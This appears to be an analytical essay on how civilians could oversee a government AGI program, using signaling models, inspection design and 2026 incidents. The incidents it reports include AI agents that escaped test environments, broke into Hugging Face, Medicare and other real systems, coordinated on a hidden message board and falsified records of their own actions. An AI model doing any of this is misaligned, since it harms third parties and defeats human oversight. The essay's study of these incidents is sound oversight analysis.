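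Civilians would often be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether safety work in an AGI program had been necessary or done properly. Suppose the managers ask for six months to test whether a model can break out of its network, and afterwards nothing goes wrong. The tests may have led engineers to fix a serious fault. They may have been unnecessary because the model was harmless all along, or the engineers may have run only half of them and been lucky. Civilians would see the same uneventful year in each case. The managers would also be both recommending the work and carrying it out, as a car mechanic does.

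Overseers may learn only roughly what experts like these know. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's, and found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose, for example, that the risk of a model escaping is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that only the managers know the number. Overseers want precautions that match the risk, while managers, who lose time to precautions, want them set 10 points lower. If overseers believed any number they heard, managers would report 10 less than the truth. Overseers would learn to add the 10 back, managers would start subtracting 20, and soon no one could rely on an exact figure.

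However, managers could credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understood the dividing line to be 70. Overseers who heard "low" would prepare for a risk of 35, the middle of the lower range, and those who heard "high" would prepare for 85. When the true risk is exactly 70, managers want precautions set at 60. That is halfway between 35 and 85, so either word suits them equally well. They prefer the response to "low" when the risk is below 70 and the response to "high" when it is above 70, so they have no reason to lie. But overseers will sometimes prepare for 35 when the risk is 69.

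The closer the two sides' interests, the more the managers can convey. If managers wanted precautions only 5 points lower, they could credibly use three categories, with cutoffs at about 53 and 87. If they wanted them at least 25 points lower, even "low" and "high" would carry no information. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as one where the sender's message does not depend on what he knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the message.

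In practice managers would not only announce a number but also hand over test results, code and demonstrations. This material would be evidence only to an overseer who could check it. An overseer who could not would still have only the managers' word, and would learn about as much from a 300-page report as from a note reading "low".

The model is too optimistic about an AGI program in assuming that the sender knows the truth and that the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own. The engineers might have no good estimate of the risk themselves, and a president would not know whether the program's director wanted precautions set 5 points lower or 25 points lower.

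*Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) models budgeting when government bureaus know more than the legislature about their own programs. Under some plausible conditions, the bureaus overstate costs and understate benefits. Legislators in the model expect this and monitor the bureaus, and even imperfect monitoring reduces the deception. Overseers who cannot evaluate everything may therefore still get somewhat more honest answers by checking what they can.

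This is consistent with the extended condition. The untrained inspectors' deterrent effect of 2.5 is too small to stop a manager who stands to gain 10 from shirking, but it would stop one who stood to gain 2. Imperfect monitoring helps to the extent that shirkers are more likely than honest managers to be accused.

Bendor and colleagues also found that a risk-averse bureau chief deceives less when the legislature makes the penalty harder to predict. This is compatible with Rizzolli and Stanca's apparently conflicting finding that risk aversion makes false alarms more damaging, if the unpredictable penalty falls on deception. A manager who can't predict the penalty for lying has reason to tell the truth, but he loses that reason if he might be punished just as severely for telling the truth.

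### Does AI widen the gap?

Weapons programs were hard to understand long before machine learning, and the political scientist Risa Brooks argues in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* that AI will make this worse. She expects civilian appointees to need technical training to oversee the military effectively, and to have trouble testing arguments that military leaders base on AI. Officers may also find it hard to explain why a machine produced a given output. In her view, this creates new opportunities for shirking and gives civilians more reason to fear that the military is hiding behind the technology.

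The new opportunities for shirking lower the hit rate, and the new grounds for suspicion raise the false-alarm rate. Brooks offers an argument but no measurements, and she writes about AI throughout the armed forces, not a program to build AGI. Such a program would probably be a harder case, because the AI system would be both a source of advice and the subject of review.

Brooks's claim does not contradict what Coletta and Feaver found. They looked at how much civilians can observe, while she asks whether civilians can understand what they observe. An AGI program could easily have excellent monitoring equipment and overseers who cannot make sense of what it shows.

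AI might also narrow the gap. Brooks suggests that civilians faced with a strange recommendation may look for AI advisers of their own. A senator's staff could ask an AI model to explain a technical report, and many of its answers would be useful. But its judgment of whether a containment test was adequate would be another credence good. The staff could not verify it, so they would have to decide whether to trust the company that built the model.

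She concludes that trust between civilians and officers will matter more than it does now. Crawford and Sobel's model gives this some support, since the expert reveals more when the two sides want similar things. Overseers would still need a way to tell a director who shares their aims from one who convincingly pretends to.

Brooks illustrates the problem with the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and Google's program AlphaGo. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move so strange that Lee left the room to think about it. She asks what civilians would do with military advice that was just as hard to understand. But AlphaGo won that game, and even a spectator who didn't understand the move could see who had won.

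### When the result shows

Civilians have usually judged specialists by their results. No president has needed to know how to weld a hull, so it is fair to ask why AGI should be different.

A layman who waits to see how ships, missiles and war plans perform in use will have a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate without knowing any engineering. The navy finds out whether a ship floats before sending it to war, and a missile hits or misses on a test range. A war plan is harder to judge in advance, but when an army is losing ground, a civilian can see it on a map and replace the general.

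The record is less reassuring when overseers can learn little about the quality of work from its results. Padded estimates have always been something like credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. If an officer tells the president that a mission needs 200,000 troops, and the president sends them and wins, he still does not know whether 50,000 would have been enough.

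In other cases the result is clear but comes too late. The Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative was a research program for an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project's software and published his objections. He argued that the system would have to work the first time, against targets and decoys with characteristics nobody could know in advance, and that engineers could not test it under realistic conditions before a war. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and crews in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs.

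Parts of an AGI program would be as easy to judge as a ship. Users would notice if the system crashed, gave absurd answers, or could not do the work that managers had promised. Overspending and missed deadlines would also be visible. The objection is right about all of this, which is a large share of what overseers would want to know.

Some dangers would stay hidden longer. A model might behave well only while engineers were testing it. A spy who copied the model would leave the original running as before. A fault in the containment might show only when a more capable model found it. A skipped precaution might have no visible effect until the day it was needed.

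If early models escaped in minor and recoverable ways, overseers could learn from the accidents, as navies learned from ships that sank. But if the first serious failure were irreversible, overseers would be in the position Parnas described, learning the result too late for it to help them. Nobody can say in advance which would happen, and the managers would have the best-informed guesses.

Until something failed, overseers would see progress much more clearly than caution. A director who skipped half the tests would appear to be on schedule, three months ahead of one who ran them all. If the overseers rewarded what they could see, they would unknowingly reward managers for shirking.

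## What would count as shirking in an AGI program?

A director who skips half the tests she was ordered to run is fairly obviously shirking, and a full count would expose her. Managers could also depart from what overseers wanted in other ways, some of which would look like diligence.

### Five ways to shirk

Managers could report only the tests that went well. Suppose engineers run a containment test five times with small changes to the setup, and the model has an even chance of breaking out each time. The chance of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. Overseers who receive only that run get a real result with correct figures. To catch the omission, they would have to think to ask how many times the test was run, which requires no technical expertise.

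A manager who overstates a rival's progress changes what the overseers ask for. A president who believes that China is six months from AGI may shorten the safety tests himself, which lets the managers race with his permission. To outsiders, the exaggeration looks like a prudent intelligence warning. If six months pass without a Chinese AGI, the managers can say that the Chinese ran into delays or are hiding their success. Feaver and Kohn describe a related habit among senior officers of offering "best military advice". Civilians tend to hear the phrase as a threat, because "best" allows only one option and a leak could embarrass a president who rejected it. A briefing that presented racing as the only responsible course would put similar pressure on the president.

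When managers postpone safety work, it stays on the schedule. Overseers see a review move from March to June and then to September, each time for a plausible reason, such as a shortage of computers or an engineer's departure. They can infer very little from one delay, but a layman could notice if safety deadlines kept slipping while deadlines for making the model more capable held.

If managers used a model internally before overseers had approved it, the only outward sign might be an unusually productive team. Under a rule against deploying unapproved models, managers could let engineers write code with one and call it testing. Such a rule can also miss dangers that arise before deployment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes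 much of the activity to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which the company has since released, so a rule that applied only to unusually large models might have missed the prototype too.

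Managers could also use classification to keep reviewers out. Special access programs restrict access more tightly than ordinary secret or top-secret work so that few people know the secret, which means managers can give a legitimate-sounding reason for any refusal. If a reviewer complains, overseers at least learn that she was denied access, but they still have to decide whether managers refused her to protect the secret or to protect themselves.

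Trade secrets raise the same doubt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR's published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, but readers of the published version can't check this.

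### What the companies knew in 2026

A false statement in a manager's report may be a lie or an honest mistake. Managers would depend on contractors, and three incidents in 2026 show how little the companies that build AI systems may know about what those systems are doing. The incidents happened in the companies' own training and testing, so they are not cases of shirking by the Pentagon's managers or contractors.

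| Incident | When it happened | Builder found out | Victim found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 (the breach); July 20 (OpenAI's role) | July 16 (the breach); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July 24 | July 27, except for one organization that Anthropic had yet to reach | July 30 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 11 (OpenAI's email arrived on September 10) | September 23 |

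In the Hugging Face case, some people at OpenAI saw the signs long before its leaders understood them. According to OpenAI, its agents began leaving each other messages in a shared software store in May, and around May 26 an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, they took the compromised system offline, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

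Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

METR later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. A manager who relied on such records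 could unknowingly give overseers a false account.

Anthropic's breaches resulted from a misunderstanding with a contractor. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company told its Claude models they had no internet access while testing them in an environment built by Irregular, an outside firm. The environment did have internet access, but neither company knew. Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organizations, in the most serious case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.

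The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found suspicious transcripts that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The evidence had been in its files for up to three months, among 141,006 test runs. The two organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. A Pentagon manager who had certified that environment as sealed would have been honestly mistaken that whole time.

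The Medicare case comes closer to deliberate silence, because OpenAI knew for weeks before it told the victim. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. The company wrote to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, 29 days later, at an inbox meant for public tips. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

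Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

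Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). News of the breach then took another nine days to get from the agency's inbox to his office. Staff first saw the email on September 11, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and briefed their minister's advisers on September 17. They had rated the impact as low. Much of this delay looks like ordinary caution, since they were checking the claim before alarming their superiors. Kwon gave a similar reason for OpenAI's delay. But the agency also cared about the timing of the news. On September 18, its security chief was planning to ask OpenAI not to publicize the breach unless both sides agreed.

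### Shirking or ignorance

If a president had asked OpenAI's incident-response leaders on July 6 whether their agents were secretly communicating, the leaders could have said no in good faith while people below them knew otherwise, according to the company's account. The president could not have told from the answer alone whether they were lying.

The decision on June 27 to let the test continue is just as ambiguous. Staff may have misread the danger, protected the schedule or made a reasonable choice given what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the decision as a failure to act on a warning, and OpenAI concedes that early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company has not published the instructions its researchers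 gave the agents. METR's assignment excluded OpenAI's investigation process, and METR did not check the claims in the company's report, so the account of what the leaders knew comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI did not fully understand what it had been teaching its models. Its investigation found that models had sometimes been rewarded in training after getting around the intended method, which may have reinforced the habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for outsiders to trace such behavior to particular training runs. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A president might have to decide whether to keep the program's managers before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

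Contractors would also help overseers decide what kind of failure had occurred, even though they have an interest in the answer. Anthropic judges that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intend. It has a reasonable case, since the models had false information about where they were. But in the most serious incident, the model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real.

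In Feaver's account, competence is one of the things civilians want from the military, so managers can fail their overseers without hiding anything. A threat of punishment can make managers disclose only what they know, though it may also affect whether they try to find out more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full review of the records would take managers time they value at 1 and have a 0.3 chance of turning up an incident. Reporting an incident would lose them 20, so their expected loss from a review is 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 7. If they skip the review, outsiders have a 0.1 chance of discovering any incident, and the penalty would then be 100, so their expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100, or 3. Managers who would never lie to the president would still do better to leave the records unread. If overseers cut the loss from a self-reported incident from 20 to 5, the expected loss from a review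 would fall to 2.5, and the managers would review the records.

Managers can also say that nobody told them what to report. In September 2026, researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, part of an episode in which OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended AI behavior, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That explanation could be true and still be convenient for the company. Overseers of an AGI program could deny managers this excuse by specifying in advance what they want reported.

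### The right to be wrong

A manager who thinks a clear order is dangerous still has to decide what to do. Suppose the president orders the program to connect a new model to a military network on Friday. The director believes there is a 5 percent chance that the model will escape and nobody will be able to recall it. She invents a paperwork problem that delays the connection by a month. She may have helped the country, but in Feaver's terms she has shirked, because civilians have "a right to be wrong".

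Feaver and Kohn base this right on elections. Civilians decide, whether or not they know best, because voters chose them and can remove them. Officers owe the president a full and frank argument before he decides, even if he has already shown which way he leans. Once he has decided, they carry out the order unless it is unlawful. Military law makes no separate exception for orders an officer considers immoral, unethical or unwise. Officers should not take their case to the press. The most senior should not threaten to resign, since the president might give way just to avoid a political crisis.

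This argument relies on voters to correct mistakes, but voters might be unable to do that in an AGI program. They cannot punish a decision they never hear about, and removing the president would not bring back a model that had escaped. The director could argue that a right to be wrong makes sense only while someone can still correct the error.

Her exception would be hard to limit. Deaths in war are irreversible, yet Feaver and Kohn still expect officers to carry out military decisions they consider unwise. A president who believes a rival is about to build AGI first may think that delay is the irreversible mistake. Overseers also could not check when the exception applied, because they cannot judge the technical question of whether an order risks an irreversible disaster. A manager who merely disliked an order could give the same excuse.

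The director's secrecy is harder to defend than her caution. If she had openly asked for a month, the president could have sought a second opinion, ordered a smaller trial or overruled her. Instead he still believes the model is safe to connect, and may base his next decision on that belief. An open warning might also have carried unusual weight. In the example built on Crawford and Sobel's model, managers wanted fewer precautions than overseers did, so a manager who reported a high risk was asking for more than her colleagues usually wanted.

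The director might argue her case as well as anyone could and still fail to make the president understand it. Feaver thinks she should then obey. That seems right for most orders, because managers who obeyed only when convinced would be running the program themselves. But when an order could go irreversibly wrong, obeying leaves the outcome to someone who may not have understood the warning. Civilians could avoid some of these conflicts by giving the director permission in advance to stop work, so that she would be obeying when she did. A standing order might, for example, let her pause any connection for 30 days if she told the president and the relevant committees the same day.

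A civilian who abuses the program poses a different problem. If the president unlawfully orders managers to use the system to read his opponents' private messages, they must refuse. Feaver and Kohn say that service members who resist an illegal order will have protection, and that officers learn to consult government lawyers when they are unsure. But a secret program might have few lawyers with clearance, and some of them might work for the official who gave the order. The law might also be unsettled if nobody had used a machine that way before.

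Carrying out an unlawful order on a large scale has usually taken many people, each of whom had a chance to refuse. If an AI system could do the work of thousands of analysts, only a handful of people might ever see the order. Much more would then depend on whether those few recognized it as unlawful and were willing to refuse.

Other abuses may be lawful, such as rushing a demonstration so that the president can announce it before an election. The president is then arguably the one shirking, since Feaver and Kohn treat the electorate as the ultimate principal. They still expect officers to obey him and leave it to voters to punish him, but voters would hear about the successful demonstration and perhaps not about the tests it displaced.

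### When president and Congress disagree

Officers who object to a lawful order have one lawful outlet. Before the Senate confirms them, top officers promise under oath to give Congress their personal, professional opinion if it asks, though they don't have to reveal what they told the president. Feaver and Kohn warn that the executive branch often regards such candor as insubordination. In a secret program, Congress would also have to know that a model existed before it could ask officers whether the model was safe.

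Congress can also make demands through its power over budgets, promotions and the design of the forces. Suppose it wants 40 containment tests before any model goes on a network, while the president wants to connect one after 10. If a statute requires all 40, an order to skip 30 of them would ordinarily be unlawful, and a manager who runs them all is working. If the number appears only in a letter from a committee chairman, it does not bind the president, and a manager who runs all 40 against the president's orders is shirking.

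The hardest case is one in which the president claims that his powers as commander in chief let him set the statute aside. The director then has two civilian principals who disagree about the law, and secrecy might keep their dispute out of court for years. A director who wanted speed could follow the president, one who wanted caution could follow Congress, and either could truthfully say that she was obeying civilians.

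Feaver and Kohn observe that politically skilled officers have learned to balance Congress and the president against each other, and they think this leads to worse policy. Their account implies that managers should follow the law first and the president's lawful orders second, and answer Congress honestly throughout. That would settle most disagreements, but not those over what the law requires. Divided government after the November 2026 elections has made such disputes more likely.

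### What managers think they were told to do

Managers also have to work out what an order means. Jeff Donnithorne's book *Four Guardians* (2018), which develops the argument of his *Principled Agents*, argues that the American armed services usually take it for granted that they will comply with civilians and ask how to do so, interpreting ambiguous policies through their own culture. He calls the services principled agents because he thinks they act on their own beliefs rather than out of self-interest.

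Donnithorne considers a policy coherent if it is clear, consistent and feasible, according to Jim Golby's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* in The Strategy Bridge. An order to build AGI before China and to build it safely would be weak on all three counts. The 2024 commission's definition of AGI contains two different standards, speed conflicts with caution, and nobody knows whether the program could meet either goal by a given date. Two managers might sincerely disagree about how much testing the order required, and each might suspect the other of shirking. One from a software company, where teams often release a product and fix it later, might think a week was enough, while one who had spent her career around nuclear reactors might take a year.

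Donnithorne also asks whether it is fair to accuse an agent of shirking when he was told to do the impossible and failed. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents behaved worst on tasks that may have had no solution, and that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent. Human managers have very different motives, but an impossible deadline would also force them to choose between admitting failure and faking success.

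Civilians and officers may even bargain over what counts as obedience. Donnithorne points out that while a policy is still being discussed, they negotiate over "implementation slack", the freedom officers will have in carrying it out. An AGI director might accept a tight deadline in return for fewer inspections. A later president who discovered how little testing she had done might call it shirking, although his predecessor had agreed to it.

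Golby, an Army strategist, thinks Donnithorne goes too far in assuming that officers would never shirk or obstruct. He writes that senior officers do sometimes want to avoid missions they consider ill-advised, and that acting on principle does no good if the principles are wrong. He adds that Donnithorne's book tests its argument only on cases from 1986 or earlier, and that year the Goldwater-Nichols Act reduced the services' power. Donnithorne's theory can therefore explain how honest managers might read the same order differently, but it gives overseers little reason to assume that managers are honest.

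A new AGI program would not have a long tradition, so much of its culture would probably come from its contractors. If most of its engineers came from companies that were racing one another, they might take "safely" in their orders to mean "with as little delay as possible" and report in good faith that they had complied.

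## Can inspections tell civilians what is going on?

Managers who sincerely believe they have complied may still be wrong, so overseers have a reason to send inspectors. Feaver classes inspections as police patrols, and they usually cover only a sample of the work. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress sensibly prefers to wait for fire alarms, because patrolling means spending a lot of time on work that turns out to be fine.

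That preference makes less sense for a secret AGI program. Few outsiders would know enough to complain, and insiders could go to prison for talking to a reporter. Overseers would have to rely more on patrols, and they may be out of practice. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes a study by Elaine Kamarck, which finds that Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to look for problems on its own.

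Scholars also disagree about how much oversight achieves when the agency has the expertise. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes expert bureaucrats will systematically mislead legislators and another that assumes oversight is enough to prevent this. In an AGI program, either camp could be right, depending on what the inspector is trying to find out.

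### What a layman could check

Much of what overseers would want to know is a matter of record. An inspector with no training in machine learning could count chips, read a list of names and compare dates.

| Question | What a layman could check | What would take an expert |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing did the program use? | Chip inventories, electricity use, job logs | Whether the computing went to the work managers described |
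| Who can reach the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it? | Account lists, badge records | Whether someone could get at them without an account |
| Did engineers run the required tests? | Dated results, signatures, computing logs for the same hours | Whether the tests were adequate |
| Where is the model running? | Lists of networks and users, visits to the machines | What the model could do from there |

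Simple checks can turn up serious problems. An inspector who asked an engineer to try loading a web page from inside the test environment could have found the internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular overlooked.

Records can also be wrong or false, and some of the records that OpenAI's agents left were. So an inspector would want logs that neither the managers nor the model could edit, such as a data center's own record of which machines were busy and when.

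### One inspection, step by step

Suppose the program must run 200 safety tests on a model before connecting it to a military network, and the managers report that they have run them all. An inspection might go like this:

1. The inspector picks 20 of the 200 tests at random and names them on the morning she arrives. If the managers picked, they could choose 20 that they knew were complete.
2. She collects the record of each test, including its date, the version of the model and the engineers who signed it off.
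3. She compares the records with the data center's logs. A test that supposedly ran for nine hours should have left nine hours of computing behind.
4. She interviews the engineers separately and asks how many times they ran each test, since managers might have reported only the clean run.
5. She watches engineers repeat two of the tests.
6. She gives the managers a draft of her findings. They may be able to show that a missing record was on another server, which would spare them a false accusation.
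7. She reports to the defense secretary and the committees of Congress, and lists anything she asked for and did not get.

If the managers skipped 20 of the 200 tests, her sample has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. Suppose she catches shirking managers at that rate and wrongly accuses honest ones 5 percent of the time. With the stakes used earlier (a penalty of 100 and a 0.5 chance of punishment), the deterrent effect is 42, more than four times the 10 that managers would gain by shirking.

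Sampling is much less likely to catch a rare but important omission. If managers skipped only two tests, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 19 percent of the time. The inspector would have to check 137 of the 200 tests to have a 90 percent chance of catching it. She would do better to check all the most important tests, but she would need an expert to identify them.

Managers who know that an inspector counts tests could shirk by writing easy ones instead of skipping them. They could run a 20-minute test of something that would take a week in a real attempt, and the record would still show the test as completed. Overseers who relied on counting alone might see compliance rise to 100 percent while the tests became less useful.

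### The board that watches the nuclear weapons plants

The closest American precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the government shielded this work from independent oversight to produce as many weapons as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm.

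Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's own account, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), attributes this to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

The law calls for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to have five members who are "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", with no more than three from the same party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports a staff of about 110 for roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites. About 65 percent of the staff are in technical positions. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports,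 which the board publishes.

The department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, but the board cannot give orders. It can make formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing but may reject.

Expert inspectors can spot omissions that laymen cannot. Los Alamos National Laboratory has to work out what could go wrong when it moves radioactive material around its site. In its latest recommendation, from January 2024, the board found that the laboratory had failed to analyze some accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. The senator who read about 40 failed escape tests had no way to notice this kind of omission.

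In another case, the design of a planned plutonium plant assumed that workers would notice a fire or spill and get out before radiation reached them. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption. The board's engineers could compare the plant with similar ones and draw on decades of experience with nuclear accidents. Inspectors of the first AGI program would have few similar programs and little experience with accidents to draw on, and might have to compare it with commercial laboratories instead.

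Nobody has measured what share of real safety problems the board catches or how often it raises false alarms. In fiscal 2024 it sent the department 20 letters with technical reports identifying safety issues, but that count doesn't show how many problems it missed. The board's accuracy is also hard to judge from its disagreements with the department. For example, the department rejected the board's Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A member of Congress without a technical adviser would have trouble telling whether the board was too cautious or the department was shirking.

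### When the inspected control the door

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had since struggled to get information about a worker's complaint and about safety at Los Alamos' plutonium facility. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that department officials denied changing their approach to safety.

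The board also had internal problems. Its acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, proposed cutting the staff from 100 to 79, and Defense Daily's *DNFSB Member Connery Slams Reorg* reports that Joyce Connery was the only member to oppose the plan. According to GAO, reviewers that year blamed the board's problems mainly on divisions among its members.

Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which limited the secretary's power to turn away the board's staff and confirmed that the board could see internal deliberations. The department revised its order, and in February 2022 it signed an agreement with the board on access. That was almost four years after the original order, and an AGI program might be finished in less time.

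The same act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so the board would empty out if a president nominated no replacements. It lost its quorum of three when Connery retired on January 31, 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). By October the only remaining member was Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum the board would be able to offer only nonbinding advice. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association said the White House had still not nominated enough members.

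The board's access got worse over the same period. In July 2025 its acting chairman, Summers (2025), told Congress that the department had denied no requests in the previous six months. A year later Lee (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called the board's access problems the most significant in its history.

One review that the board could not carry out was of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas. Its staff wanted to examine them because stray electricity in a nuclear explosive can be extremely dangerous. They drew up an agenda and asked for 33 documents from Pantex, a national laboratory and the headquarters of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons plants. They held rounds of meetings in January and February 2026. On March 11 the administration paused its cooperation, including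 the delivery of documents, while it considered whether the board had legal authority to look at the testers.

Two senior officials, one of them Greg Sosson, had just sent new instructions to the department's field offices. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The officials could point to the law, which makes the board an adviser, excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its functions, and limits it to defense nuclear facilities, which don't include every building on a weapons site. They also claimed a right to keep draft standards and internal deliberations private.

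In an April letter to the energy secretary, Lee (2026) replied that the law gives the board access to what "the Board considers necessary", so the department cannot decide what is necessary. She also noted that the officials had left out the sentence after the weapons exclusion. That sentence entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its work. The board seems to have the better reading of the statute, particularly since Congress rejected similar claims after 2018. But the department held the documents, and by July the secretary had not answered her.

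Seven of the eight denials concerned meetings, schedules and routine reports, and the other concerned technical reviews. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) says that in Nevada the board could not see unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. A layman could read most schedules, and inspectors need them to know when to visit. Managers of an AGI program could hinder an inspection by withholding the same kind of material, without having to argue about science.

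Congress can at least see this happening, because the law requires the board to report denials every six months, and anyone can understand a count that goes from zero to eight. Overseers of an AGI program could go further and treat an unexplained refusal as a failed inspection. That would make some managers with legitimate secrets look guilty, unless they explained the refusal to a cleared official outside the program.

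### Inspectors general and the GAO

An AGI program run by the Pentagon would already have two auditors, the department's inspector general and the GAO. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets inspectors general see their agency's records, subpoena information and take complaints from whistleblowers (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). They can therefore investigate problems that others report as well as look for problems themselves.

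Both auditors have weaker powers over secret work. The Inspector General Act allows the defense secretary to block an audit that would require access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then report the block to Congress. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could try to keep the GAO out of an AGI program by giving it that designation.

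Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has the technical depth to test how an AGI program manages its risks. She suggests a special inspector general for the program, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailouts. A special inspector general could hire people who understand AI and would oversee only this program. She wants the office to look for safety measures that only appear to work, which counting completed tests would not reveal. But she acknowledges that few people know both AI and auditing. She also recommends a separate technical board, modeled on the nuclear safety board, to which she would give binding powers.

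A special inspector general would still be easy to fire. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. That September, in *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could then give notice and dismiss them again.

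Members of independent boards may be no safer from removal. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that Congress cannot stop the president from removing members of the National Labor Relations Board without cause, as Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) explains. A Bureaucracy Times blog post, *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), reports that the Supreme Court has since ended removal protections at independent agencies.

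A president who suspects the program's managers has good reason to keep an inspector who uncovers problems. But if the president himself is rushing the program, the inspector's findings threaten him, and Congress would do better to rely on the GAO. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him.

### Evaluators inside the companies

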